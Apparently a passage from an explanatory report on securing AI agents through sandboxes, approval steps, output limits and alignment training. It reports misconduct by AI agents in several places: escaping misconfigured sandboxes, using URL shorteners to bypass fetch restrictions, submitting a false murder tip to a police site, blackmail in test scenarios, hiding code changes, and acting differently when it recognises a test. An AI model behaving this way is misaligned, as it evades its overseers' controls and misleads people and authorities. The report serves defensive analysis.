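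Both depend on a correct configuration. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later reviewed its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Sandboxes therefore need regular tests, just as conventional monitors do. For example, a short program could try to reach an outside address before each run and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds.

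Restrictions can also have gaps that their designers did not foresee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL shorteners, which supply a substitute web address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

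An agent can stop and ask a person before taking an action that nobody can undo. This pause gives the system a safe state, but the person has to pay attention. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful request about once every five days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A designer can reduce the load by having the agent ask only about irreversible actions. The request can also show where its information came from. A reviewer is more likely to notice a problem if the screen shows that a payee's account number came from a web page.

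### Where the firm guarantees come from

A smaller input or output space can explain some of the firmest guarantees, because it makes a conventional check possible again. This explanation fits the customer-service agent with three actions and the file reader that can answer only yes or no. It fits the dual LLM pattern less well, because the quarantined model can still read any text and the email that the system sends can still contain any text. The dual LLM pattern instead limits which decisions the untrusted text can influence.

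A better explanation is that a firm guarantee covers only the decisions that conventional software makes. Limiting the outputs a model can choose from is one way to give such software a decision. A sandbox instead lets the model write any command but limits what the command can affect. Lean's guarantee is just as firm for very long proofs, because conventional software checks them. Most filters for free text and all model judges leave the decision to a heuristic or another network, so they offer no guarantee even when they work well.

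The guarantees don't cover the other decisions, which the model still makes. An action selector can send a customer who has forgotten a password to the payment settings. A file reader can overlook a real invoice. CaMeL's quarantined model can summarise a patient's record wrongly even when CaMeL protects the record from a stranger. In each case, the output has the permitted format and breaks no rule.

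In practice, agents sometimes take actions that are permitted but wrong. Adelante tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 adversarial customer-service cases, and the model took an unsafe action in six. In one case, it sent a replacement for a damaged item even though the customer had refused to provide photos. In another, it shipped a second parcel although its tool showed that the first was still in transit. The model was allowed to send replacements, so a list of permitted actions would not have stopped it.

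Designers can often take one more decision away from the model. Before a second parcel goes out, a conventional program can check that the tracking status of the first is "delivered" or "lost" and that the customer has uploaded a photo. But judging whether the photo shows a damaged item requires another neural network or a person.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model submitted a tip through the site's form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The site's records list the tip as spam,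 and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The page contained an ordinary form and nobody had attacked the model, so an input filter would have found nothing. Separating reading from acting would not have helped much either, because the task was to find something to do on the page and then do it.

According to ABC News, Anthropic had given the model written restrictions that forbade it to log in, open accounts, type in personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Conventional software enforcing exactly this list might well have allowed the tip, since a witness statement is not a purchase and "destructive" is too vague for a program to check. An added rule against submitting any form would have prevented the incident if the browser tool had enforced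 it, and the tool would not have needed to identify the text as a witness statement about a murder. The rule would also have blocked many harmless tasks, because websites use forms for searches and bookings too.

A sandbox would have been just as effective. Anthropic could have given the model stored copies of the pages, so that submitted forms never reached a real website. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company has since taken the more drastic step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. Evaluations that use stored pages are less realistic, because they can't test how an agent copes with a live website that responds to its actions.

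A person asked to approve the tip would probably have rejected it, but requiring a person to approve every form would have defeated the purpose of generating tasks automatically. A model judge would have cost less and had a reasonable chance of detecting that a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. But a judge asked only to check the five written prohibitions could have made the same mistake as the agent.

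The incident therefore supports external restrictions, but it also shows their main weakness, which is that a general-purpose agent on random web pages can always take another kind of action that nobody has thought to forbid. Anthropic's staff, who know their models well, had written five prohibitions without including a ban on forms, which looks obvious now.

### Training safety into the model

Some developers train safe behaviour into the model to address that weakness. People don't need a written rule against giving the police false witness statements, because they understand why it is wrong. A model with the same understanding could apply it to situations that no designer had listed. That understanding would also protect people when the model runs outside any wrapper, with tools its makers never saw.

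Some of the best evidence comes from fictional scenarios in which an agent can resort to blackmail, as leading models sometimes did in earlier research. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that training which explained why a response was right worked better than examples alone, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the company's misalignment test. The advantage of explanations suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of approved answers.

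Newer models have kept improving on broader tests. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and false reports of finished work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight, and the larger Opus 5.5 did better still on most of them. No filter or sandbox could have produced these improvements, because a flattering answer doesn't break any rule that conventional software can check.

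The evidence has two limits. First, even if none of the 4,100 sessions had contained a lie, the 3/n rule would only put the rate below about one in 1,400, or 730 lies in a million sessions. Second, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, the company withheld full results from an expanded set of scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation.

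Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score in the blackmail scenarios, yet it sent the false tip through a web form, where it faced no conflict and had nothing to gain. This is limited evidence against training, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and its successors may do better. But after Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, its researchers published new case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

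Anthropic's response combined both approaches. The company attributed most of its October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It said it was modifying its training to make this less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Sizov reports that the company considered alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, and cut off live internet access in the meantime. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, although they go further by calling the alignment of opaque models intractable.

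Combining training with firm restrictions doesn't necessarily multiply their benefits. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions in a million tasks, of which 90 are forbidden form submissions and ten are wrong answers in a permitted format. A browser restriction blocks the 90 submissions. If training prevents the same 90, the two together still leave ten harmful actions, rather than the one expected if their benefits multiplied. If training instead prevents nine of the ten wrong answers, it leaves 91 harmful actions by itself but only one when combined with the restriction. For an agent that already has firm restrictions, developers therefore learn more from measuring how training affects the permitted actions than from an overall score.
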